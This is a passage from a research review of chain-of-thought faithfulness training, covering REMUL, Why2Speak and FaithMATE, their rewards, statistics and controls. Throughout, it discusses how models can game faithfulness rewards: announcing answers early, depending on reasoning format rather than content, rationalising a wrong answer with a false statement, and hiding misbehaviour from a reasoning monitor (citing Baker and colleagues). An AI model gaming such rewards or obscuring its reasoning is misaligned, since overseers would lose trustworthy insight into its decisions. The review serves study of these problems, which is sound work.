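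This explanation does not fit REMUL, whose accuracy rose by 1.8 points along with both scores. Low accuracy is also not enough to produce a high score. The version trained to acknowledge cues was the least accurate, but it had the lowest added-mistakes score on every benchmark and tied for the lowest average on early answering. REMUL's gains on the two tests are therefore better evidence than its cue results that its answers depend more on its reasoning, although the gains are small, at about 0.03 each.

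But the published scores don't quite fit the description. If the curve shows accuracy, the original model's score of 0.580 on BBEH implies about 42% accuracy with partial reasoning, compared with 31.3% with full reasoning. On ZebraLogic, the same calculation gives 48% with partial reasoning, compared with 32.6% with full reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short is unlikely to help that much, so the developers probably calculated the scores using a step that the description omits. For example, if they tested only questions that the model had answered correctly, lower overall accuracy would affect the scores less.

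A higher added-mistakes score can also mean that the model has become worse at correcting errors. After REMUL training, Qwen used phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" less often on all four benchmarks. On BBEH, the average fell from 4.37 to 3.70 per chain. The REMUL paper presents this as a move towards clearer, more direct reasoning, but von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from mistakes.

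### Whether the speaker could announce its answer

A speaker could game the matching reward by writing "the answer is B" at the start. The listeners would see this at every cut, and if they copied that answer each time, the chain would earn all nine points even if B were wrong.

The early-answering results give little sign that this happened. A model that puts its answer near the start can give the same answer when the rest of its reasoning is missing, which should lower the score. REMUL's score instead rose on three benchmarks and fell only slightly on MuSR, from 0.332 to 0.325. But if the curve shows accuracy, these results are reassuring only about correct answers. A speaker that gave wrong answers early would be wrong wherever its reasoning was cut off, and would therefore score highly. Lanham and colleagues' version would detect this, because the early wrong answers would match the final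 ones.

Other models can finish the reasoning from a quarter of it, while the speaker needs more of it to answer, because the listeners keep reasoning after the cut and the early-answering test makes the speaker answer immediately. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning further with answering immediately by giving weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning.

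On competition mathematics, weaker models that had to answer immediately became correct only after the answer had appeared in the text in 94.5% of the cases analysed. When the models could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the answer had appeared. In 494 of these earlier successes, the text helped by setting up an approach about as often as by supplying partial results. A model's reasoning can therefore help weaker models without stating the answer.

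Removing explicit answers from the text before the listeners read it would make the reward harder to game. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used another language model to remove them. Different models still gave the same answer more often after reading the same reasoning. On medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including some agreement on wrong answers.

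Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, offer another safeguard. They record how far into a chain a weaker model first answers correctly and measure how evenly these points are spread, using normalised entropy:

spread = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log(number of possible positions)

Here h(x) is the share of chains for which the first correct answer comes at position x. The score is 0 if these answers all come at the first cut and 1 if they are spread evenly through the reasoning. Adding this score to the reward would discourage a speaker from announcing its answers at the start, but it would also penalise a speaker whose reasoning becomes clear early for good reasons.

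### Agreement without the speaker's help

Listeners may also match the speaker because they would have chosen the same answer without its reasoning. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) points out that two models may agree on a correct answer because each can produce it alone. Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence that the speaker's reasoning led the listener to its answer.

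This can distort REMUL's reward. Suppose all three listeners would choose A unaided. A chain that ends in A will probably earn most of the nine points even if it is unclear, while a clear argument for B has to change the listeners' answers. GRPO would then favour the answer the listeners already prefer. Subtracting the listeners' score without the reasoning, as CST does for its simulator, would remove some of this advantage.

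REMUL's developers tested whether the mix of listeners mattered by training two other versions of Qwen. Each cell gives accuracy followed by cue acknowledgement.

| Listeners | BBEH (%) | ZebraLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.3 / 56.7 | 32.6 / 67.3 |
| Three different models | 33.3 / 59.3 | 35.7 / 70.1 |
| Three copies of Qwen | 33.6 / 57.3 | 35.4 / 68.0 |
| One model, chosen at random | 29.2 / 56.1 | 32.0 / 68.5 |

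Using three copies of Qwen as listeners gave about the same accuracy as using different models, but less acknowledgement. With one listener, accuracy fell below the original model's. The developers conclude that REMUL needs several different listeners. The accuracy results support using more than one, perhaps because an average over several completions is less noisy. The evidence for using different models is weaker, because their advantage in acknowledgement is about one response on BBEH and close to one standard error on ZebraLogic. One random listener also produced slightly more acknowledgement on ZebraLogic than three copies of Qwen, contrary to the developers' statement that using a single listener eliminated the gains.

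### Followable reasoning and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought can lead other models to an answer without being the reason the speaker chose it. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the matching reward tests whether partial reasoning is sufficient for another model, so it gives no direct evidence that the speaker used that reasoning.

Training results also suggest that reasoning can become better at producing agreement without becoming more faithful. Pal and colleagues used GRPO to train two small models on medical calculations with a reward only for correctness. When five other models read their reasoning, average agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for one and from 0.25 to 0.46 for the other. In REMUL's experiments, though on different tasks and models, correctness training lowered cue acknowledgement and both dependence scores. With the joint reward, the matching score also rose during training,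 but none of the three faithfulness measures improved on average.

Much of what helps a reader predict a model's answers is information about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that a Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to models that had not written the reasoning. A listener reward would favour task information even if it revealed nothing about the model that wrote it.

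The wording of a step is also a poor guide to its effect on the model that wrote it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by restarting the model many times before and after the step and comparing how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error. The first suggestion had no effect, but the second raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text were poor at identifying which steps had mattered, although training helped, especially for solutions with wrong answers.

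Du and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model on moral questions with and without a cue. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it, because the cue usually made the answer almost certain from the start. Other models might follow the responses with the cue easily, but the reasoning in them had little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues caution that a step with no measured effect can still be logically necessary if the model would almost always have written something equivalent.

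REMUL's developers treat legibility, or how easy reasoning is to read, as closely related to faithfulness. They had gpt-oss-20b rate the legibility of Qwen's reasoning. The average rating was 93.2 for the original model, 94.7 with the matching reward alone, 94.1 with REMUL, 93.2 with the joint reward, and 91.1 after correctness training. These differences fit the idea that the matching reward makes reasoning clearer, but a rating based only on the text measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

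The ratings also come from a fairly capable model, and REMUL's listeners were about as large as its speakers, so neither the ratings nor the listeners' results show whether weaker models could follow the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested this for 12 other reasoning models by having two much smaller models complete their chains of thought. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th in how much its reasoning helped the smaller models.

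## A dependence reward that did not make reasoning more faithful

The REMUL study cut reasoning short only to test its models. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) made a similar test part of the reward, giving Qwen3-8B a bonus when shortening its reasoning changed its decision. Neither the decisions nor the faithfulness of the reasoning clearly improved. A control with meaningless text suggests that the bonus partly rewarded something other than dependence on the reasoning's content.

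### Deciding when to speak

The model acts as an AI assistant in a group conversation and must decide at each turn whether to speak. It should speak if everyone has accepted a wrong deadline, for example, but not if a colleague has already corrected it. The conversations come from *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 models to write about 16,000 of them, each with two to six human speakers. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the decision points.

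Because silence is usually right, accuracy would flatter a model that never spoke. Mendi and Bent therefore use macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for speaking and one for staying silent:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For speaking, precision is the share of the model's interventions that were right, and recall is the share of needed interventions that it made. The main test has 400 decision points, and the published error rates imply that 38 of them called for speaking. A model that never spoke would be right 90.5% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.475.

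When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, it spoke at 99% of the points where it should have stayed silent, and its macro-F1 was 0.096. With reasoning, its macro-F1 was 0.536. Fine-tuning the model to give only the decision raised the score to 0.620 but left no reasoning to inspect. When the fine-tuned model reasoned first, it scored 0.367.

### The reward and the results

The faithfulness reward multiplies correctness by a bonus for dependence:

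reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Correct is 1 if the decision is right and 0 otherwise. Dependence is 1 if shortening the model's reasoning changes its decision and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 1.3 for a right decision with dependence, 1 for a right decision without it, and 0 for a wrong decision.

Mendi and Bent trained one model with this reward and another with a reward for correctness alone, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt.

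| Training | Macro-F1 | False interruptions (%) | Missed opportunities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 23.2 | 57.9 |
| Accuracy reward | 0.520 | 32.9 | 39.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 0.549 | 25.4 | 47.4 |

The model trained with the faithfulness reward took 20 of the 38 opportunities to speak, compared with 16 for the untrained model, but it interrupted wrongly eight more times. Mendi and Bent treat all three macro-F1 scores as indistinguishable because the differences fall within the variation between training runs. However, they report the variation between runs for dependence, not for macro-F1.

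The way they shortened the reasoning is another reason to give the 0.549 little weight. They trained two versions of the faithfulness model. One compared the complete reasoning with reasoning cut off partway and scored 0.500, while the other compared the complete reasoning with an empty reasoning block and scored 0.549. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3 to answer directly after an empty block, so emptying the block also switches the model out of its reasoning mode.

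The decision after an empty block doesn't depend on the content of a rollout's reasoning. Suppose silence is right and the model speaks when the block is empty. Every rollout that chooses silence then gets a reward of 1.3, and every rollout that speaks gets 0. If two of four rollouts are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.65, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0.

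GRPO's normalisation therefore cancels the bonus, unless random sampling makes the decision after the empty block vary between rollouts. The difference between 0.520 and 0.549 may be little more than variation between two runs with the same training signal. Yu, Chen and colleagues left filler text out of the rewards they compared with CRoS for a similar reason, since the filler replaces the reasoning with text unrelated to the rollout.

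Cutting the reasoning partway avoids this problem because each rollout has its own first half. It also gives the bonus more weight than its nominal value of 0.3. If all eight rollouts are right and two earn the bonus, the mean reward is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.13. The advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if only two of the eight had been right. Mendi and Bent used this version for their tests of faithfulness.

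### Full, shortened and filler reasoning

Suppose one speaker says a deadline is Friday and a colleague corrects it to Thursday. The model reasons, "One speaker gave the wrong deadline. A colleague has already corrected it, so I should stay silent." If the program stops the reasoning after the first sentence, the model speaks instead, and the reward counts this change as dependence.

The missing sentence may have been the model's reason for staying silent. But the model might also speak whenever something disrupts its reasoning, regardless of the reasoning's content. To distinguish these explanations, Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which in this example could be a few sentences about the weather. The table shows how the results could differ when the model stays silent after its full reasoning.

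| First half only | Filler | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | Speak | The model may need only a normal reasoning passage to stay silent |
| Silent | Speak | The content of the first half helped keep the model silent |
| Speak | Silent | The content of the first half pushed the model towards speaking |

For the untrained model, keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with filler changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is also what the model does without reasoning. Mendi and Bent conclude that much of the 27.7% came from disrupting the format rather than removing content. A decision can therefore depend on whether a normal reasoning passage is present, even if it doesn't depend on what the passage says.

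The prompt affects what the model does without reasoning. Nama and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, given a different prompt, always stayed silent when it did not reason first. A reward based on cutting the reasoning could therefore favour silence under one prompt and speaking under another.

To measure the effect of content, Mendi and Bent subtract the share of decisions changed by the cut from the share changed by filler. This dependence gap was a modest but statistically reliable 0.126 for the untrained model. Training did not increase the gap, which averaged 0.029 over three runs with the accuracy reward and 0.084 over three runs with the faithfulness reward. No run exceeded 0.110.

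Mendi and Bent write that the dependence they targeted did not improve. But the gap is not what they rewarded, and the two can move in opposite directions. A right decision in the table's top row earns the bonus without adding to the gap, while one in the middle row increases the gap but earns no bonus. If training made the model change its decision more often after a cut, and filler had the same effect as before, the gap would shrink. Their results do not rule this out, because Mendi and Bent give the separate rates for cuts and filler only for the untrained model.

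The gap also doesn't measure dependence on the second half of the reasoning. If a decision depends entirely on the last sentence, both the cut and the filler will remove that sentence. This matters because the model may decide late. Mendi and Bent trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the decision from the model's internal activations. Guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, close to the 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the conversation. The probes' score was still about the same three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

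The final score may partly reflect a conclusion the model had just written down. But if the decision forms late, some of the changes that Mendi and Bent attribute to format may show real dependence on the missing half.

Filler can also change a model's accuracy by itself. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that some raised its accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers. The size of the gain varied with the filler and the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, got almost no arithmetic right with any of the fillers and often failed to follow the required answer format. Using several kinds of filler would make the control more reliable. So would adding a paraphrase, as Akter and colleagues did, because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the content.

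### When every rollout makes the same mistake

If the model should speak but all eight rollouts stay silent, every rollout gets a reward of 0. No reward differs from the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. The dependence bonus doesn't help because it multiplies a reward of zero, and a fixed penalty for missed opportunities would lower every reward equally.

This affects a model's most confident mistakes. If the model has a 5% chance of making the right decision, all eight rollouts will be wrong 66% of the time. Doubling the group to 16 reduces this to 44%. With a 1% chance of being right, the figures are 92% and 85%.

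In Mendi and Bent's original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups had identical rewards within the group. They then made sampling more random, doubled the group size and trained for 250 steps instead of 150. Only about 3 in 16 groups then had identical rewards, but performance levelled off at about the same point as before. They take this as evidence that the model was not simply undertrained. However, they tracked performance on only 60 decision points, probably eight or fewer of which called for speaking, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. The remaining groups with identical rewards may also have included the most confident mistakes.

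The problem is common in other uses of GRPO. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the training signal shrinks as the rewards in a group become more alike. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a run on competition mathematics in which 58.8% of training steps produced groups with identical rewards, and the share rose during training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. The correlation doesn't show that the missing signal held the models back, since weaker models fail more problems anyway.

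One possible remedy, which Mendi and Bent suggest but did not test, is to compare rewards with an average across many prompts. If that average were 0.7, the rewards for eight wrong decisions would each be 0.7 below it, and training would make those decisions less likely.

A reward that subtracted half a point for each missed opportunity reduced missed opportunities to 15.8%, but false interruptions rose to 79.0% and macro-F1 dropped to 0.261. The penalty made the model speak more often, but did not make it better at recognising when it should.

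### Variation between training runs

The table shows the dependence gap for each training run. Runs with the same reward differed only in their random seed, which controls the random choices made during training.

| Run | Accuracy reward | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

The faithfulness reward appeared to increase the gap by 0.18 in the second pair of runs and to reduce it in the third. On average, the gap was 0.056 larger with the reward, but this difference is only about one standard error.

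The −0.070 and both results of 0.110 were significant in statistical tests on the individual decisions, because each trained model behaved fairly consistently across conversations. These tests would not have revealed the problem, because they do not show what another training run would produce.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this kind of variation by repeating the same training with different random starting values and data orders. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

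Repeating the evaluation matters too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. It was largest on small tests, such as one with 30 questions, where a single answer changes the score by more than three points.

When Yu, Chen and colleagues tested CRoS on 2,500 unfamiliar puzzles instead of 500, its lead over the outcome reward fell from 5.0 points to 1.3. CRoS also beat the outcome reward with a larger model and with different training data, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance, but they don't report repeating any of the training runs.

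### Controls against gaming

Replacing reasoning with filler text tests whether a model has learned to depend on the presence of a reasoning passage rather than its content. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added CIR, their early-answering measure, to an outcome reward and had more success than Mendi and Bent. CIR rose, accuracy stayed about the same, and the reasoning contained more task-specific steps. But they did not compare cutting the reasoning short with replacing it with filler, so some of the increase in CIR could still come from dependence on format.

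Held-out measures, which are not part of the reward, test whether a model has learned to satisfy only the measure used in training. For example, a model could increase its early-answering score by stating its answer only at the end of its reasoning. When Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different points in the same reasoning, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68.

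Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded reasoning that let another model reach the same answer without seeing the question. A model could take a different shortcut here and earn the reward by repeating the question in its reasoning. They removed paraphrases of the question and scored the reasoning again, and the score still improved. Comparing a simulator's predictions with and without the chain of thought similarly excludes gains that come only from answers becoming more predictable.

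A reward can also improve the behaviour it targets without improving related behaviour. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) rewarded vision-language models for reasoning that agreed with their answers, and agreement improved. But when the training data also included misleading captions, training could collapse into shortcuts, and the models did not become reliably better at resisting them.

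The held-out measure must test faithfulness. In *Why2Speak*, the reason the model gave for speaking matched the dataset's category 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after training with the accuracy reward and 47.4% with the faithfulness reward. The model named the right reason more often, but this doesn't show that it acted on that reason. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people who labelled the same 120 samples agreed on only 38% of them.

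Balanced data can reveal when a model earns its reward by always doing the same thing, such as always or never mentioning a cue. In the speaking task, researchers should also report dependence separately for decisions to speak and decisions to stay silent. Because nearly all changes were from silence to speaking, a model could seem more dependent on its reasoning just by choosing silence more often.

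Repeating the training several times reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky result for an effect of the reward. It does not rule out that the model is gaming the reward, because it could learn the same shortcut in every run.

A detector that was not used in training can reveal whether a model has learned to exploit weaknesses in the detector that was used. Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide misbehaviour from it. Mendi and Bent kept their probes out of the reward for this reason. The probes showed no clear difference between the trained and untrained models in when the decision formed.

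The independent judge that Yu, Chen and colleagues used to test for cue acknowledgement sometimes counted vague phrases such as "the provided information" as acknowledgement. They therefore repeated the test with a program that required the reasoning to name the source of the cue. The acknowledgement rate fell to 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the outcome reward alone, but most of the gap between them remained.

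## Whether training on one faithfulness measure improves the others

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, uses held-out measures systematically. Their framework, FaithMATE, trains a model on one measure of faithfulness and then scores it on six. If the training makes reasoning more faithful in general, scores on the other measures should improve too.

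FaithMATE has four steps:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. A program scores each chain on the chosen measure.
3. SFT trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring chain, or DPO trains it to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one.
4. The trained model writes new chains for test questions, and all six measures score them.

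Sun, Wang and colleagues used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The questions came from OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science and supplies a relevant fact with each question, and from LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. They gave no reward for correct answers.

Five of the measures are contextual, meaning they use only the model's input and output text. Early answering, added mistakes and filler each measure the drop in the probability of the original answer. If cutting the chain of thought short lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the score is 0.30. The paraphrasing test rewords the first part of the chain and lets the model continue. Because the meaning stays the same, the answer should too, so the best score is about zero, and a negative score means the original answer became less likely. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the prompt words that influence the answer with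 those that influence the reasoning.

The sixth measure is parametric, meaning it changes the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained on every measure except CC-SHAP, which they thought required too much computation. By their timings, however, CC-SHAP takes 5 minutes per example and the parametric measure takes 20.

### Making the model forget a step

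*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduces the parametric measure. They argue that deleting a step from the text is a weak test, because the model's parameters may still contain the information in that step, which lets the model reconstruct it. They instead remove the information from the parameters, a procedure known as unlearning.

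Suppose the question is which wheel would stop a car fastest, and one step of the reasoning is "Water reduces friction". A short round of extra training makes the main words of that step less likely, while a second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for other reasoning steps close to the original model's. The altered model then answers the question without reasoning first. If its answer changes, the step counts as faithful. The program then repeats the process for the next step, starting again from the original model.

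Tutek and colleagues counted a whole chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changed the answer. FaithMATE uses the share of steps that do so:

share = (1/T) Σ 1[yᵢ* ≠ y]

T is the number of steps, y is the original answer and yᵢ* is the answer after the model has unlearned step i. The term in brackets is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. If unlearning changes the answer for two of five steps, the share is 0.4.

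Using the share of steps that matter reduces the advantage of long chains, which have more chances to pass by accident. In Tutek and colleagues' experiments, unlearning a step also changed between 0.5% and 5% of answers to other questions from the same dataset. But a model can raise its share by leaving out steps that don't matter. Dropping two such steps from the five-step chain would raise the share from 0.4 to 0.67, even though the same two steps matter. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale, since the average length of Qwen's chains on LogiQA fell only from 284 tokens to 271 after training on this measure.

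Because the altered model answers without reasoning, the test measures whether the chain includes knowledge that the model uses anyway, not whether the answer depends on the chain. A model that chose its answer before writing could score well by listing the facts behind its choice. The test is therefore closer to a measure of disclosure than of causal dependence, although it concerns stored knowledge rather than cues in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava note that it applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes cases where reasoning changed the answer.

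An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. The unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer, so Tutek and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on faithfulness. FaithMATE's use of OpenBookQA adds a further problem, because a model that has unlearned the supplied fact can still read it in the prompt.

### How far the gains transferred

The table shows the average change in each score, first on OpenBookQA and then on LogiQA. "Unlearning" is the parametric measure.

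| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistakes | Filler | Paraphrasing | Unlearning | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.029 / 0.024 | −0.004 / 0.003 | 0.019 / 0.033 | −0.002 / 0.018 | 0.032 / 0.008 | 0.028 / 0.004 |
| Added mistakes | 0.023 / 0.018 | 0.036 / 0.060 | 0.013 / 0.027 | −0.019 / 0.005 | 0.010 / 0.019 | 0.027 / 0.016 |
| Filler | 0.030 / 0.012 | 0.011 / 0.008 | 0.018 / 0.025 | −0.002 / 0.011 | 0.040 / 0.026 | 0.012 / 0.007 |
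| Paraphrasing | 0.023 / 0.007 | −0.005 / 0.021 | 0.020 / 0.015 | 0.009 / 0.018 | 0.021 / 0.018 | 0.033 / 0.010 |
| Unlearning | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.003 / 0.021 | 0.020 / 0.022 | −0.019 / 0.005 | 0.048 / 0.032 | 0.020 / 0.032 |

Most changes are positive but small. The largest average gain on the unlearning measure is 0.048, or about one more step that matters in every 20.

Training on a contextual measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 combinations of model, dataset, training method and measure. Five of the eight failures were with Gemma on LogiQA. For example, training Gemma on early answering with DPO lowered its unlearning score by 0.066.

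In the other direction, training on the unlearning measure improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer is more consistent in this direction and recommend the unlearning measure as a training target. But the LogiQA count excludes Llama trained with SFT because that model did exceptionally badly on the contextual measures. It improved on only one of the five, by 0.0001, and its early-answering and filler scores each fell by about 0.044.

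Excluding a run because of the outcome being studied makes transfer look more reliable than it was. Sun, Wang and colleagues also kept the corresponding Llama runs when they counted transfer in the other direction. With the missing run restored, the LogiQA count is 24 of 30, and the average LogiQA gains in early answering and filler fall by about half. Transfer from unlearning to contextual measures then succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 83% in the other direction, so the difference in consistency disappears.

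The results still lend some support to their recommendation. Among the four tests that alter the reasoning text, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA (67% overall). Training on the unlearning measure improved these four tests in 75% of cases, even with the missing run restored. But its average gain on them was not especially large. On OpenBookQA it was 0.007, compared with about 0.013 for training on filler or paraphrasing, measured on the three tests each did not target.

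Transfer also depended on the pair of tests. Training on either early answering or filler improved the score on the other in 20 of 24 cases, but the other pairs of text tests showed improvement in only 76 of 120. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text changes, while the other three reward it for changing its answer.

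CC-SHAP is the most useful held-out test of the contextual measures, because no model was trained on it and it does not alter the reasoning. It improved in 53 of the 59 cases counted, usually by 0.03 or less. The average gain of 0.032 in the bottom row of the table is probably too high. It includes a reported gain of 0.101 for Gemma, which started at 0.9085, and that would put Gemma's score above CC-SHAP's maximum of 1. If Gemma's gain was 0.0101, the average is about 0.014.

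Sun, Wang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for one model on each dataset. For Gemma on LogiQA, 34 of the 50 changes were clear gains and 9 were clear losses. Llama on OpenBookQA had 37 clear gains and 6 clear losses, and all 6 losses were on the paraphrasing test. These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which could easily matter when the effects are this small.

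### Effects on accuracy

On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in all 30 configurations, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. Qwen gained the most, rising from 79.2% to 99.0% after DPO on early answering. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper also reports an original accuracy of about 89% for Qwen on the 100 questions used for a closer reading of its reasoning.

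On LogiQA, accuracy rose in 17 of 30 configurations, and the average change was less than 0.1 points with either training method. Some configurations changed more, with one gaining 5.6 points and another losing 4.8. The loss came from the Llama run that Sun, Wang and colleagues left out of their transfer count.

The gains on OpenBookQA could be a side effect of how FaithMATE chooses its training examples. If chains that score well on faithfulness also tend to reach the right answer, training on them would teach the model to answer correctly even without an outcome reward. Comparing the accuracy of the preferred and rejected chains would test this.

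### What changed in the reasoning

To see what each measure had rewarded, Sun, Wang and colleagues read the chains whose scores rose most after DPO. For each of the four text tests, they took the 20 largest gains, all from Qwen on OpenBookQA. These 80 entries covered only 27 questions, 15 of which appeared under more than one test.

They attribute the shared gains mainly to better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. In the question about stopping a car, Qwen reasoned before training that dry brake pads gave the most friction, but then chose wet ones. After training, it wrote that water "acts as a bonding agent" and increases friction, and chose wet ones again. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning now supports the answer, but only because Qwen replaced a true statement with a false one. The new reasoning may describe more accurately why Qwen chose wet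 pads, or it may just be a more consistent rationalization of the same wrong answer.

Some gains appeared on only one test. Sun, Wang and colleagues see less after-the-fact justification in their early-answering results. When asked how we can tell that fur colour is inherited, Qwen originally explained inheritance before comparing the options. After training, it compared the options first, and its early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. They acknowledge that the original reasoning was sound. A model can raise this score just by giving the decisive information later, even if it hasn't changed how it chooses its answer.

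The eight gains that appeared only on the added-mistakes measure all came from chains that became more concise, with their average length falling from 899 characters to 730. Every answer was correct before and after training. Repetition can help a model notice and recover from a wrong word, so removing it could raise the score by making the model easier to mislead.

Chains that improved most on the unlearning measure often referred more explicitly to the supplied fact. In one, Qwen directly connected the statement that tree roots can crack a sidewalk to the option about broken concrete. In another, about what a person can see, the wording hardly changed but the score rose by 0.77. Only one to three of these chains also appeared on each of the other lists. Tutek and colleagues similarly found that people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the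 effect of unlearning it.

### Merging separately trained models

Since no text test reliably improved all the others, Sun, Wang and colleagues tried combining models trained on different tests. They subtracted the original parameters from each trained model's parameters, then added a weighted sum of two such differences to the original model:

merged model = original + λ(w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the differences, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and λ controls the overall size of the change.

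The best pair was early answering and filler. For Llama on OpenBookQA, the early-answering score was 0.121 originally, 0.148 after training on early answering, 0.167 after training on filler, and 0.376 for the merged model. Merging also raised the filler score from 0.155 to 0.380, far above the score of either separate model.

But all six merged versions of Llama did worse on paraphrasing than the original model. For the best pair, the score fell from −0.022 to −0.040. A model that had become more sensitive to any change in its reasoning would show this pattern, although sensitivity to harmless rewording increased much less than the other measures changed. Adding two similar differences also moves the model further from its starting point, so enlarging a single difference might have produced some of the same gain. Sun, Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also do not report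 the merged models' accuracy, so the large scores could have come with a loss of accuracy.

### What transfer can prove

Successful transfer is evidence that a model has not just gamed the measure it was trained on. A model that had only learned to put its answer at the end of its reasoning would score better on early answering, but there is no obvious reason its unlearning score would rise. The 40 successes out of 48 are therefore more informative than transfer between two tests that alter the text in similar ways.

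The early answering and filler tests give especially similar scores. On LogiQA, the original scores of Gemma and Llama differed by only about 0.002 between the two tests, even though early answering removes part of the reasoning and filler replaces all of it. Both tests may largely measure how the model reacts to a disrupted chain of thought, as Mendi and Bent's filler control suggested for their own reward.

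Measures can also improve together because they share a flaw. Scores on the early answering, added mistakes and filler tests can all rise, as LIFT's can, just because the model becomes more confident in the answer it gives after the full chain of thought.

Accuracy is another possible common cause. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) adjusted a measure of dependence on reasoning for models' preferences for certain answer options. The adjusted measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74). A link to accuracy could help explain the results on OpenBookQA, where accuracy rose everywhere. It explains the LogiQA results poorly, because transfer was about as common there but average accuracy hardly changed.

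Some of the improvement may not depend on which measure is chosen. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler measure raised the filler score by 0.018, slightly less than training on early answering, paraphrasing or unlearning did. Part of this gain might come from training on the model's own chains for similar questions, particularly with SFT. Training on randomly chosen chains would show how much, but Sun, Wang and colleagues report no such control.

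Tests in which the faithful explanation is known give more reason for caution. Zaman and Srivastava tested several measures on explanations whose faithfulness they controlled, and none beat guessing on every model and task. On fact-checking, early answering favoured the faithful explanation 75% of the time for a Qwen model but 42% for a Gemma model. Filler followed the same pattern, at 82% and 28%, so the two measures did well on the same model and badly on the same model. Paraphrasing did best, beating guessing in five of eight tests, but its score improved least often when FaithMATE trained models on the other text tests. Agreement with other measures is therefore a poor guide to which measure is right.

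In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed. This gave them 3,066 labelled chains from ten models. Most measures scored close to 0.5, the score for guessing. The best reached 0.70 for whole chains, and a different one reached 0.59 for single steps.

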